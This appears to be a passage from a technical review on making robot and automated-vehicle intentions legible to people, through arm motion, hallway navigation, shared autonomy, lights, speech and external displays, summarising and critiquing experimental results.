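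A further objection is that people may not exaggerate when they want to be understood. Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, asked 14 people to reach for one of two bottles standing 5 cm apart. In one condition, the experimenter sat opposite and ignored them. In the other, he watched, and they had to show him which bottle they wanted through the movement alone. When he watched, they rarely exaggerated their paths noticeably, except in some arrangements where one bottle partly blocked the other. Instead, they slowed down, taking 750 milliseconds on average rather than 650, and opened their hands to the widest point earlier in the movement. Many also changed their grip, for example taking the nearer bottle from the side and the farther one from the top.

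The researchers judged exaggeration by eye from ordinary video, looking for deviations of about 15 cm. An earlier experiment with more precise equipment had found deviations of up to 1.6 cm, too small to see in the researchers' video. So people may exaggerate slightly, but not nearly as much as a robot whose path is optimised for legibility. In the pilot phase, the two participants who made large, sweeping movements already knew about the research.

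Kebüde and colleagues then gave a simulated robot arm every combination of the four cues: a slower movement, an earlier opening of the hand, a different grip and an exaggerated path. Thirty people watched 96 videos and stopped each one when they were sure of the target. The score was the fraction of the video they had watched, or 1 if they guessed wrong, so lower is better. With no cues, the average was 0.533. Exaggeration alone worsened it to 0.629, but all four cues together gave the best score, 0.444.

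Exaggeration worsened the average score when the grip stayed the same, whichever other cues were present, but improved it slightly in three cases out of four when the grip changed too. The benefit of slowing down is less certain because the score is a fraction of the video's length, so someone who needs the same number of seconds to decide will get a better score on a longer video.

Kebüde and colleagues leave open the possibility that robots should sometimes exaggerate their motion. They point out that their participants watched on a flat screen with poor depth cues, and that the arm always swung horizontally, whatever the observer's viewpoint. Nikolaidis and colleagues found that people understood an arm better when its path suited their viewpoint, which suggests that the fixed direction of the swing matters. How people move also does not establish which robot motions help them as observers.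 A person can show which bottle she wants with a small change of grip, but a robot with a simple gripper may have to rely mostly on its path.

No single style of motion has performed best in every comparison. Kebüde and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple or straight movements were as expressive as exaggerated ones, depending on how humanlike the robot was. In *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion*, Bodden, Rakita and colleagues (2016) compared several methods in a series of experiments and found that their relative merits depended on the design of the arm and the measure of success. The case for exaggeration is strongest when two objects are close together and the observer can see the sideways movement and would otherwise expect a direct path. In a crowded scene, pointing the hand at the target seems safer.

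### Learning to turn legibility up and down

A robot that exaggerates every movement wastes time and energy, so recent work has tried to make legibility adjustable. Much of this work uses diffusion models, which are also used in many image generators. A diffusion model is trained to remove random noise that has been added to examples. It then produces something new by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. In robotics, the result is a path or a series of arm movements, and extra inputs, such as the position of the goal, guide the process.

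Legibility Diffuser (Bronars, Cheng and Xu, 2024) adds a term that pulls the path away from the other object as the model generates it. This makes the path legible, but the system adds the term in every scene, even when the observer is unlikely to be confused.

Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, built a system that can adjust how legible a robot's motion is. At a setting of 1 the motion is as legible as possible, at 0 it is meant to be predictable, and at −1 it is as ambiguous as possible, which might be useful against an opponent. To train the system, they generated a large variety of curves from a start to a goal, scored each for legibility, ranked the scores and spread the ranks evenly from −1 to 1. One diffusion model learned to produce a rough path for any setting, and a second learned to turn that path into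 robot actions.

The observer model behind these scores is simpler than Dragan and Srinivasa's. It estimates the probability of each goal from how close the hand is to it, without calculating how efficiently the hand got there. For two goals, the result is much the same as with squared velocity, since the probability of the true goal keeps rising as the hand moves away from the other. The training curves stay within set bounds, which prevents extreme paths. These bounds work as a rough trust region, but Shi and colleagues did not check with observers whether the bounds are in the right place.

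The dial's settings come from ranks, so 0.5 means "more legible than three quarters of the training curves" and doesn't correspond to any particular level of confidence in an observer. Zero is the middle of the ranking, which may not be the most direct path.

In simulated reaching with two blocks, the system always reached its target, and its calculated legibility rose smoothly as the researchers raised the setting that controls it. At the highest setting, it matched Legibility Diffuser. For example, on a measure of distance from the wrong block in the flat version of the task, the two scored 1.96 and 1.97 for one target, while an ordinary diffusion model scored 1.54. Shi and colleagues did not test the system with people, but say they plan to do so next.

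Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, replaced the dial with an automatic switch between two styles. They trained an ordinary diffusion model on 200 demonstrations, froze it, and then trained two small add-on networks, one on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and one on the most efficient fifth. Before moving, the robot computes an ellipse around the region between itself and its goal. It uses the legible style if another candidate object lies inside the ellipse, and the efficient style otherwise. This is a simple version of Dragan and Srinivasa's proposal to limit the robot's exaggeration according to the scene.

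The table shows their results for a simulated arm reaching for one of two blocks. Separation measures how far the hand stays from the wrong block, with more weight on early moments. Both measures are scaled against the training demonstrations, and higher is better.

| System | Ambiguous scene: separation | Ambiguous scene: efficiency | Clear scene: separation | Clear scene: efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
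| Ordinary diffusion model | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Automatic switch | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

In ambiguous scenes, the system with the switch took a much more direct path than Legibility Diffuser but achieved somewhat less separation. In clear scenes it was the most efficient of the three. All three reached the right block in more than 98 percent of trials. The comparison with Legibility Diffuser is less reliable because its official code was unavailable, so Jacquet Crétides and colleagues had to rebuild it and choose its settings themselves. They also combined the two measures into an overall score that gives more weight to separation when the blocks are close together and to efficiency when they are far apart. The switch follows almost the same rule, so its good overall score is partly a result of how the score was designed.

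They also ran the system on a real arm without retraining it, and the arm swung wide to show which of two nearby blocks was its goal. Generating a movement took about 5 seconds, which could be too slow for working beside a person who keeps changing what she is doing. As in the simulations, they did not measure what an observer understood, and they leave user studies to future work.

These evaluations show that a robot can learn to vary its path without missing its target, but not that people infer the goal sooner, because distance from the wrong object is a poor substitute for an observer's judgement. In the worked example, the hand is 4.5 units from the wrong cup at (3, 1) and only 2.8 units from it at (1, 1), so the wide detour scores better. A hand that backed away from both cups could score well too. The measure therefore cannot detect when people think the robot is going to neither goal,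 which is the problem that led Dragan and Srinivasa to introduce the trust region. They confirmed that problem only by asking people.

*Legible Shared Autonomy*, which is not one of these diffusion systems, did test adjustable legibility with people. Its robot helps a person steer it and puts a variable weight on showing her which goal it has inferred. Legible motion reduced users' effort by 47 percent in a simulation study and by 27 percent with a physical robot. But these users already knew the goal and only had to see whether the robot had inferred it correctly, which is easier than working out the goal from the motion alone.

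## Robots that share a task or a space with people

In most experiments on legible arm motion, people watch a robot and guess its goal, and nothing else depends on their answer. Someone who works beside a robot has to act on her guess, so she needs to infer whatever determines her next move.

A person taking an object from a robot knows that the robot is handing it over, but she also needs to know where the object will stop and at what angle so that she can prepare her grasp. Keenan and Dessing (2025), in *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers*, studied handovers in virtual reality. A simulated arm held out a small peg for about half a second before withdrawing it, and people could take the peg only if they approached at nearly the right angle. They performed better when the arm turned the peg to its final angle earlier in the movement.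 In a separate experiment, people reached more quickly and in a straighter line when the arm moved first than when it waited for them to start. They did worse with the waiting arm even when it timed its arrival to match theirs, perhaps because they could not tell where to reach until it moved.

When a person and a robot fill an order together, she may need to know the robot's goal, which at first only the robot has access to. When they meet in a hallway, she needs to know on which side the robot will pass, which depends on what both of them do. When she steers an assistive arm, the goal is her own, and she needs to know whether the robot has inferred it correctly. That inference is about her, so when the robot reveals it, she is the one to correct any mistake.

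### Filling tea orders with a robot

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 18 people fill tea orders with a two-armed robot. For each order, the robot fetched one of four coloured cups while the person gathered ingredients from bins that matched the cup's colour. The person could not usefully start until they had some idea which cup the robot was reaching for. Each round had four orders, and the third was the main test because its cups stood close together and far from the robot.

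Everyone did the task three times, once with each kind of motion. The predictable motion went directly to the cup. The legible motion came from optimising the legibility score, so it swung away from the other cup. The functional motion came from a standard planner that searches at random for a collision-free path to the goal, then trims some of the detours. All the movements took the same time.

The functional planner produces a different path on every run. Dragan and colleagues generated a small set of paths for each situation and used the one with the lowest legibility score, so the functional motion was close to a worst case. The results for this motion show how much harm a misleading path can do, but they probably exaggerate the harm from a typical functional path.

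Coordination time ran from the robot's first movement until the person named the right colour or reached for the right ingredients. It was 33 percent shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 people were faster with legible motion. Coordination took much longer with functional motion than with either of these. In the first order, where the cups stood far apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion, which was already clear enough.

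The effect on total task time is less certain. Functional motion made the whole order significantly slower, but the difference between legible and predictable motion was not significant (p = 0.27). People took slightly longer to gather the ingredients in the legible condition, and on video some of them hesitated and looked back at the robot because they had inferred the goal early but were not yet sure of it.

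Even so, the saving in task time may well be real. Of the 18 people, 15 finished sooner with legible motion, and a split that uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time if the two kinds of motion were equally fast. The published statistics match an analysis that treats the 54 measured times as coming from 54 different people, which can easily miss a small saving that nearly everyone makes.

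In the questionnaires, participants rated functional motion significantly lower on every scale, including fluency, trust and comfort. They tended to rate legible motion above predictable motion, but none of those differences was significant, and they felt equally safe with both. The preference was clearer when they had to choose, with 12 of the 18 preferring legible motion overall. Legible motion also scored significantly higher on a combined measure of which robot was fastest, easiest and most liked.

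Several people thought the random detours in the functional motion were intentional. One thought the robot was searching before it chose a cup, and another felt that it had tricked her. People can therefore infer intentions from a robot's motion even when its planner does not account for observers.

Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues, in *Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a task in which each partner had to infer the other's intent. The person picked up a cup, and the robot had to take one from the opposite side. The robot then carried its cup to one of two bins, and the person had to pour into the same bin. The 18 participants rated the team's fluency and the robot's contribution and capability significantly higher when the robot moved legibly. The effect on how soon participants moved towards a bin was marginally significant (p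 < 0.09).

This is nearly the reverse of the tea-order results, which showed a clear gain in time but few clear differences in ratings. One reason may be that many of the people pouring cups tried to pour at the same moment as the robot rather than finish quickly. Someone who knows which bin to use but waits to pour with the robot will look slow to infer the goal, so coordination time can understate how much she has understood.

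### Why the helpful motion also seemed the expected one

People tended to rate the legible motion as both clearer and closer to what they expected. Dragan and colleagues had predicted the first result, but they thought the predictable motion would better match people's expectations. Some people called the legible motion direct or efficient, although it was the less efficient of the two. Others mistakenly said that the predictable motion had started towards the wrong cup.

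The researchers concluded that people had rationalised what they saw, believing they would have expected whichever motion they found easiest to coordinate with. To test this, the researchers showed 16 people online one of the practice movements, asked them to imagine how the robot would reach in the test situation, and then played both videos. These people were not gathering ingredients and did not need to guess the goal early. They chose the predictable motion as the better match about 70 percent of the time.

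The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The correlation of 0.91 between ratings of legibility and predictability does not clearly show that people barely distinguished the two, because it includes the functional motion, which scored badly on both. One very poor condition can produce a high correlation by itself. The follow-up is also less conclusive than its reported p value of 0.0251 suggests. A one-sided test would give that value for 22 choices out of 32, so each person probably chose twice. A two-sided test would give almost exactly 0.05.

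The earlier result with HERB also fits this explanation poorly. People who only watched HERB on video found its exaggerated path at least as expected as the direct one, so something other than coordination can also make a legible path seem natural.

If people do rationalise, a robot may be able to exaggerate its motion more beside a busy partner than in front of someone who is only watching. In that case, asking people after a shared task whether the robot moved as they expected would also partly measure how easy the robot was to work with. Dragan and colleagues left open whether people who work with a legible robot for long enough come to expect its motion in advance.

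### Passing a robot in a hallway

Unlike the cups in the tea-order study, which stayed in place while the person decided, people in a hallway move, and their movement changes what the robot should do. Goyal and colleagues built a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long out of room dividers. People walked back and forth to put stickers on an easel at each end, and on every trip they met a wheeled robot head-on.

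In the first study, each of the 45 participants encountered five versions of the robot. All five used the same basic controller, which updated the robot's movement 20 times a second. It predicted that the person would keep walking at her current speed and direction, and scored 250 possible movements over the next three seconds for safety and efficiency. Four of the versions also scored movements higher if they signalled an intention.

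The destination version treated the two ends of the hallway as the possible goals. The fixed-side version used imaginary goals to the left and right of the hallway's end and steered towards one chosen at random in advance. The adaptive-side version used the same imaginary goals, but kept estimating which side the person would take and chose the other. The last version, social momentum, treated the person and the robot as two bodies turning around each other. The direction of the turn shows which side they will pass on, and the amount of angular momentum shows how clearly they have settled on it. The robot favoured movements that strengthened the turn already under way.

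In the table, competence and discomfort are average ratings on a nine-point scale. Clear passing time is how long before the closest approach the robot and the person were steadily on course to pass each other at a comfortable distance. The robot's share is the fraction of the collision avoidance that came from the robot's changes of movement.

| Version of the robot | Competence | Discomfort | Clear passing time | Robot's share |
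|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 0.14 |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 0.09 |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 0.18 |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 0.19 |
| Social momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 0.23 |

People's average acceleration, which rises when they have to speed up or slow down abruptly, was significantly lower with all three side-signalling versions than with the other two. People rated the two versions that adapted to them as significantly more competent than the rest. They found the destination version more frustrating than either adaptive version, and more demanding mentally and physically.

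Adapting the robot's behaviour to the person seems to have changed people's impressions more than their walking. Participants rated the fixed-side robot as less competent than the adaptive ones, and some complained that it didn't respond to them, but participants' acceleration was not significantly different.

People answered a questionnaire item on whether they could tell quickly and accurately "where the robot wants to go", and their answers did not differ significantly between the versions. The wording may explain this, since the item covered the robot's destination but not the side on which it would pass. The destination was never in doubt because the robot travelled back and forth between the same two ends.

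The same fact makes the comparison with goal legibility less than fair. The most legible path to either end of a hallway is the efficient one, so the version that signalled its destination added no useful information and tended to drive down the middle. Its poor results show only that signalling a destination is pointless when everyone already knows it, and doing so might still help in an open lobby with several exits.

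It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit came from signalling. A robot that moves to one side early shows the person where it will pass, but also gets out of her way. Clear passing time can't separate the two effects, because it would rise even if the robot swerved widely around someone who never looked up. The ranking by clear passing time is close to the ranking by the robot's share of the work.

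The fixed-side robot chose its side without regard to the person or to custom. Across all the meetings, 69 percent of pairs passed on the same side, which suggests that people had a convention. Pairs followed it in 81 percent of meetings with the destination robot but only 51 percent with the fixed-side robot, yet people walked more smoothly beside the fixed-side robot. Its advantage therefore did not come from picking the customary side, but it may still have come partly from making room.

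In the second study, another 45 people walked the hallway while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. They met only the adaptive-side, social-momentum and no-signal versions. Their acceleration was again lower beside the social-momentum robot than beside the one with no signal, and both legible versions produced a longer clear passing time. But their ratings did not differ significantly between the robots.

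Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted people may respond to a robot's movement without consciously working out what it intends. The results are consistent with this, but the robot clearing a path for people who were not looking could also explain them. The researchers expected legible motion to help distracted people more than attentive ones, but found no evidence that it did. The robot's top speed was 0.33 metres per second, about a third of walking pace, so participants probably did not need to watch it closely.

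### Showing a user what the robot thinks she wants

If a person steering an assistive arm with a joystick can't tell that the robot has guessed her goal correctly, she will keep steering when she could let go. If the robot has guessed wrong, she may not notice until the arm is well off course.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) uses the arm's own motion to show her the guess. The robot can't plan a whole legible path in advance, because her next push on the joystick may change everything. It therefore scores one small movement at a time:

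legibility(a) = log P(a | inferred goal) − log P(a | most easily confused other goal)

Here P(a | goal) is the probability that a person heading for that goal would make movement a. The robot calculates it by modelling the user as noisily rational, with a preference for movements that bring the arm closer to her goal with little effort. The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. It is zero when a movement fits both goals equally well, and negative when the movement fits the wrong goal better.

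The robot then chooses the movement with the highest value of

w × legibility(a) − distance left to the inferred goal after a

where w sets how much legibility counts. With w at zero, the arm simply takes the most direct route.

Suppose the hand is at (0, 0), the robot has inferred that the user wants a cup at (1, 3), and another cup stands at (−1, 3). The rationality parameter is 3, and each movement is 1 unit long. Moving straight towards the right-hand cup is 2.3 times as likely for a user who wants that cup as for one who wants the other. Moving diagonally to the right, at 45 degrees, is 5.2 times as likely, but leaves the hand 0.15 units farther from the cup than moving straight would. If these were the only two options, the robot would move diagonally whenever w was above about 0.18.

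Like the path score, the ratio can't show that a movement fits neither goal. The robot considers only directions within a cone around the direct route, which limits how strange any single movement can look.

The direction of the movement shows which goal the robot has inferred, and the strength of its assistance is meant to show how confident it is. The user starts with 60 percent of the control, and her share can fall to 20 percent as the robot becomes more confident and the arm gets closer to the inferred goal. If she lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely. The robot's influence is therefore weakest at the beginning, when a path planner would signal most strongly. A robot with its own goal can reveal it immediately, but this robot has to watch the user for a while before it can make a useful guess about hers.

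### When more legibility stops helping

The researchers tested the method with 20 people, who steered a circle on a screen towards one of two targets close together. The system paused halfway through each attempt and asked which target the robot had inferred. In separate attempts, people rated the robot from 1 to 10.

| Weight on legibility | Identified the robot's inferred goal | Intuitiveness | Quality of collaboration |
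|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 3.90 | 4.25 |
| 5 (medium) | 96% | 6.70 | 7.00 |
| 10 (high) | 99% | 8.35 | 6.95 |

Without legible motion, people did little better than chance. The medium setting nearly eliminated their mistakes, so the high setting had almost no room to improve on it. The collaboration rating levelled off at about 7 out of 10, although it had room to rise. Some participants found the robot too assertive at the high setting, even though its motion was easier to read. The user's effort also didn't fall any further between medium and high. The ratings deserve some caution because each person gave them after a single attempt at each setting.

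The test with a physical arm compared only one legible setting with none, so it can't confirm that the benefit levels off. Fifteen people steered the arm towards one of two small boxes 8 cm apart. Legible motion raised the average collaboration rating from 5.28 to 8.17, but reaching the box took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9, a 12 percent increase. Effort, measured as the average push on the joystick at each moment, fell by 27 percent, but total effort fell by only about 18 percent because people steered for longer.

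Neither experiment directly tested what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. In principle, legible motion should expose the mistake sooner. But the robot also takes more control as its confidence grows, so the user would have to correct an arm that resists her more strongly. The researchers acknowledge that this could make a wrong belief harder to ignore.

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, found a similar limit when they revealed the robot's guess through an interface instead of motion. They had 25 people use a joystick and an assistive arm to put groceries on shelves and sort recycling. In some conditions, the system revealed only the object it predicted the person wanted, and in others it also gave its confidence in the alternatives.

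When people could see which object the robot had inferred as their goal, its guess was right more often and changed less often. The inference software was the same in every condition, so the improvement must have come from people steering more clearly once they could see the robot's guess. Adding the confidence figures did not significantly improve either measure further.

People's preferences depended on the task. On the shelving task, 52 percent liked the display with all the candidates and confidence scores best, and 24 percent preferred the one that marked only the inferred object. On the more cluttered sorting task, the figures were 16 and 48 percent. One participant enjoyed seeing the confidence scores while shelving but did not look at them while sorting.

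## Lights, gaze, speech and displays as signals of intent

A robot's motion reveals an intention only if that intention changes how the robot moves, and only after it has started moving. While the robot stands still, an observer has only her earlier beliefs to judge whether it is waiting for her to pass, planning its next job or stuck. An internal fault may not show in the motion. Motion is also a poor guide to the robot's goal when there are many possibilities, as in the crowded row of cups. Someone looking elsewhere will miss the motion entirely.

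Lights, gaze, projected paths, sounds and speech can fill these gaps, but the observer has to interpret them differently from movement. She can make sense of a reach towards a cup by assuming the robot is efficient. That assumption won't help her with a pulsing white light, because nothing about the light connects it with its meaning. She has to know the code already, or guess it from something similar, such as a car's indicators. An observer model for these channels must therefore include the codes she knows.

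### What each channel can convey

*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of signalling intent on one four-legged robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot. In the study, 210 people each watched ten short videos of the robot at a crossing, turning, passing someone or starting to move, and after each video chose what it would do next from six options. They were right about 14 percent of the time with no signal, 44 percent when the robot leaned, bowed or gestured, 58 percent with lights, 82 percent with speech and 88 percent with text.

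The comparison makes speech and text look more effective than they are. Someone who had just read "TURNING LEFT" on the robot only had to pick "Turn Left" from the list, and the researchers had enlarged the display in the videos. More surprisingly, people who saw no signal rated their confidence at 4.7 out of 7, although they did no better than random guessing. With body movements, people were more accurate but slightly less confident, at 4.2.

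Lights need no shared language, and a designer can vary their duration, sequence, brightness and colour, as *The Power of Color* (2018) points out. People may understand some meanings by association, but they have to learn the others. Lights are therefore best for showing a few simple states, and they fail when the observer doesn't know the code or when one colour stands for several things.

A robot with a head can look where it is about to go or at the person it is addressing, but not at both. *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021) describes an earlier experiment in which people felt more comfortable when a robot kept eye contact than when it looked at its goal, so looking at the goal may be more informative but less reassuring. In another experiment, people passing a robot felt more comfortable and understood its motion better when it used indicator lights than when it used gaze. Observers can read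 gaze only if they assume that the robot looks where it is going, which a robot with cameras on all sides does not need to do.

A path projected on the ground is easier to interpret because it appears where the vehicle is about to drive. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025), 14 participants instinctively read a single projection as the vehicle's path. With several projections, people trusted the vehicles more than they did without any, but nine of them struggled to interpret the projections quickly when a vehicle changed its behaviour. Without projections, people sometimes thought a vehicle that was stopping for them was malfunctioning.

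Augmented reality adds graphics to what a person sees through a headset or phone. *Seeing Thru Walls* suggests that these graphics can show a robot's intentions more clearly than lights or gaze, and they could also show a robot that is out of sight. But only people with the device can see them, so augmented reality suits co-workers better than passers-by.

Sound reaches people who are looking elsewhere. Simple tones can convey urgency, which affects how fast people respond, but they don't indicate a direction. Speech can state a direction, a fault or a request, but listeners have to know the language and hear the robot over background noise. In a crowd, they also have to work out whether the robot is talking to them.

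### Lights against speech and gesture, online and in a museum

*Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for a wheeled robot to give the same messages. One used only a strip of lights on the robot's base, and the other used a small humanoid robot, mounted on the base like a driver, that communicated through gaze, gestures and speech. The researchers showed videos to 97 people online, then repeated the experiment with 139 visitors to a science museum in Munich, who watched the real robot in groups of 5 to 30. The table gives the share of answers the researchers counted as correct, combining the online and museum results.

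| Message | Lights | Correct | Humanoid | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, please | White, pulsing | 39% | Waves and asks for assistance | 85% |
| About to turn left | Yellow, sweeping along the strip | 33% | Looks and points left, says "Turning left" | 77% |
| Internal error | Red, pulsing | 77% | Shakes its head, crosses its arms, says something went wrong | 91% |
| Path blocked | Red, pulsing | 77% | Looks and points at the obstacle, asks people to clear it | 54% |

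The yellow sweep imitates a car's indicator, but two thirds of the answers missed its meaning. It may also be ambiguous about direction, since the robot's left is on the right of anyone facing it. The study couldn't test this, because people could answer that the robot had announced a turn but not which way.

The lights' apparent advantage on the blocked path is misleading because the list of answers had no option for an obstacle, so the researchers counted "an error occurred" as correct. Someone who heard the request and answered that the robot wanted attention had arguably understood more than someone who saw the red light and chose "error". The robot also used the same red pulse for an internal fault, which a passer-by can't fix, and for an obstacle, which a passer-by could move. When the humanoid gestured at the obstacle without speaking, the share of "error" answers fell from 54 to 28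 percent, and some people thought it only wanted attention.

The average legibility score across all messages was 0.65 online and 0.35 in the museum, on a scale where 1 means every answer was correct. Scores for the lights fell the most. Schreiter and colleagues suggest that noise, distractions and awkward viewing angles contributed to the drop. Online participants could also replay the videos. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the overall scores are lower than the percentages for individual messages seem to allow. Even so, the drop is a reason to doubt that people on a pavement would score as highly as the participants in Cohen and colleagues' online study.

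### Displays on automated vehicles

Pedestrians sometimes rely on a driver's eye contact or wave before they cross. An automated vehicle may have no driver to give these signals, so designers have proposed external displays such as light bands, symbols and text, often called external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs). In virtual reality, people generally like them. *eHMI for All* (2026) tested displays with people acting as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, and found that average trust rose from 2.97 to 3.72 and understandability from 3.11 to 3.93.

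A display that people trust can be dangerous when it is wrong. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, had 60 people cross a virtual road in a room-sized simulator where they could walk freely. The researchers told them that a pulsing light band on the approaching car meant it was yielding. The band was right in the first 18 trials in which it came on. Then it came on and the car kept going. Of the 53 people in the analysis, 19 were on the road when the car reached them. (The researchers had excluded seven people who often walked in front of cars that showed no light and didn't stop.)

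The light normally came on a second before the car braked for half the participants, and a second after for the others. People in the early group stepped onto the road sooner. About the same proportion of each group stepped out at the false signal, although the researchers had expected the early group to be more vulnerable to it. After six more correct signals, the light gave another false signal. This time nobody in the early group was on the road, compared with 5 of the 25 in the late group. The early group may have learned to use the extra time to check that the car was slowing down.

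A car can also signal accurately that it is slowing down but mislead people about why. In *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024) had 30 people cross in front of a virtual car that slowed either to let them pass or to join a queue at a red light. In both cases, the car flashed its headlights, pulsed an unfamiliar light band or gave no signal, and nobody explained the signals. The researchers looked at crossings that began while the car was between 6 and 39 metres away, when its intention was hardest to judge.

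| Why the car slowed | No signal | Light band | Flashing headlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the pedestrian cross | 21% of trials | 21% | 34% |
| To join the queue | 11% | 7% | 17% |

People could partly tell from the car's movement alone whether it was giving way or only joining a queue. The unfamiliar light band had no significant effect. Flashing headlights, which British drivers commonly use to give way, encouraged crossing in both situations and led to more collisions than the band did. People understood the headlights more easily because the signal was familiar, but they took it to mean that the car was giving way even when it was not.

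With practice, people in this experiment became more cautious and relied less on the display alone. Experience doesn't always make people more cautious, since the false signal in the simulator came after a run of correct ones. *Pedestrians' Understanding of a Fully Autonomous Vehicle's Intent to Stop* (Hochman, Parmet and Oron-Gilad, 2020) also found learning over time among 20 people. They tended to look at the display before deciding but didn't necessarily follow it, and often hesitated when they did follow it.

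### Several vehicles at once

On a busy street, pedestrians may face several signalling vehicles at once, a situation that the experiments with one vehicle do not test. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had 45 young adults cross two lanes of automated cars in virtual reality while a headset tracked their gaze. Cars in one lane stopped for them, while cars in the other did not. Some displays described the car's action ("Braking" or "Driving"), and others told the pedestrian what to do ("Walk" or "Stop").

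With no displays, people waited an average of 11.7 seconds before crossing. When only the nearer lane had displays, the average wait fell to 8.9 seconds with descriptions ("Braking" or "Driving") and 7.6 seconds with instructions ("Walk" or "Stop"). When both lanes had displays, people waited longer than with none, averaging between 13.4 and 15.0 seconds. They rated the instructions as more useful and satisfying than the descriptions.

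Ye and colleagues counted a person as misled if she looked at the non-stopping cars and waited less than a threshold time, which they set from trials where the stopping cars had no display. The table gives the percentage of people misled in each combination.

| Display on the cars that did not stop | Near lane stops: "Braking" | Near lane stops: "Walk" | Far lane stops: "Braking" | Far lane stops: "Walk" |
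|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 42% | 11% | 53% |
| "Driving" | 29% | 4% | 7% | 9% |
| "Stop" | 31% | 4% | 11% | 47% |

"Walk" misled the most people when the other lane had no display. A pedestrian could easily take it as permission to cross the whole road, though it applied only to the car's own lane. With displays in both lanes, neither wording was consistently safer. A far-lane "Walk" misled 47 percent of people when the near cars displayed "Stop" but 9 percent when they displayed "Driving", perhaps because "Walk" and "Stop" are both instructions to the pedestrian, who has to choose between them.

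The measure is indirect, since a good display might also let people look and wait less. But people counted as misled by the far lane had about five times the odds of a near miss in the near lane, after allowing for the other factors. A near miss meant the car arrived less than 1.5 seconds after the pedestrian left its path. In the near lane, this gap averaged 2.6 seconds without displays and between 1.2 and 2.0 seconds in every combination with them. So people left themselves less margin even when the displays had made them wait longer.

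There is less evidence about how these signals work when several pedestrians are present. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a car might light its band for one person, and another person it won't stop for might see the same light. They tested only participants crossing alone, and they recommend testing groups.

### Design practices and standards

Experiments support some of the usual design advice. The two-lane results support describing the vehicle's action rather than telling the pedestrian to walk, at least when other vehicles have no displays. Signalling shortly before the vehicle brakes helps people start crossing sooner, and this timing didn't make the first false signal any more dangerous. Designers should also avoid giving a familiar signal a new meaning, because people will act on the old one.

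Support for using several channels at once is weaker than designers might expect. In Cohen and colleagues' study, adding a matching signal did not make people more accurate than a single explicit signal. It did produce the highest confidence, about 6.1 out of 7, but that is not a benefit if the signal is wrong. Participants could see and hear everything clearly, so the study didn't test a second channel where it should help most, when noise or a bad viewing angle blocks the first.

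Designers also try to make signals agree with the motion. Cohen and colleagues found that conflicting cues had only small effects on confidence and trust, but their participants watched videos with nothing at stake. In the road simulator, where people acted on the signal, a light that contradicted the car's motion led about a third of them to move into the car's path.

Other recommendations rest mainly on judgement. Schreiter and colleagues propose lights for simple states and several channels together for intentions, but they didn't test a robot that did both. They describe lights as equally effective for errors, although the humanoid did better in their own results, by 91 to 77 percent. The case for lights is that they are simple and robust. Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching pedestrians that a display may be meant for someone else, which is sensible but also untested.

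According to Schreiter and colleagues, industrial standards such as ISO 10218 and ANSI/ITSDF B56.5 give little guidance on turning essential information into legible signals. BS 8611, which the British Standards Institution introduced in 2016, is a broader guide to the ethical design of robots.

IEEE 7001 is a transparency standard from the engineers' professional body IEEE. *IEEE P7001*, a paper on the draft, explains that the standard treats transparency as something an assessor can measure and test. The standard defines separate levels of transparency for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. IEEE later ratified the draft (*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, 2023).

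The separate levels matter because an investigator may need a detailed record, while a bystander needs to know within a second or two whether to step back. Designers still have to turn each level into actual signals. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes an experiment that followed the standard's specifications for non-expert users and bystanders by having the robot give more and better information, adding gestures to its speech and putting up signs.

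More information isn't always better. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) warns that inappropriate transparency can make a system less ethically acceptable, and that transparency can conflict with security. Displays may also put bystanders at risk. At the two-lane crossing, bystanders had more information when the cars had displays, but they crossed with less time to spare.

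## Task plans that match expectations, or explain the difference

A light or a spoken phrase can announce a robot's next move. But a longer job, such as searching a damaged building, takes many moves, and a person may understand each one without seeing why the robot chose that sequence. The robot can either follow the plan the person expects, or follow its own best plan and tell the person what they need to know to understand it.

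A task planner searches for the sequence of actions that reaches a goal at the lowest total cost. It represents the world as a state, which is the set of facts that hold at a given moment, for instance that the door is locked and the robot has the key. Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before the robot can take it, and effects that change the facts. The goal is a set of facts that the robot has to bring about. Researchers often write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, because many planners accept it.

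### Why the cheapest plan may surprise people

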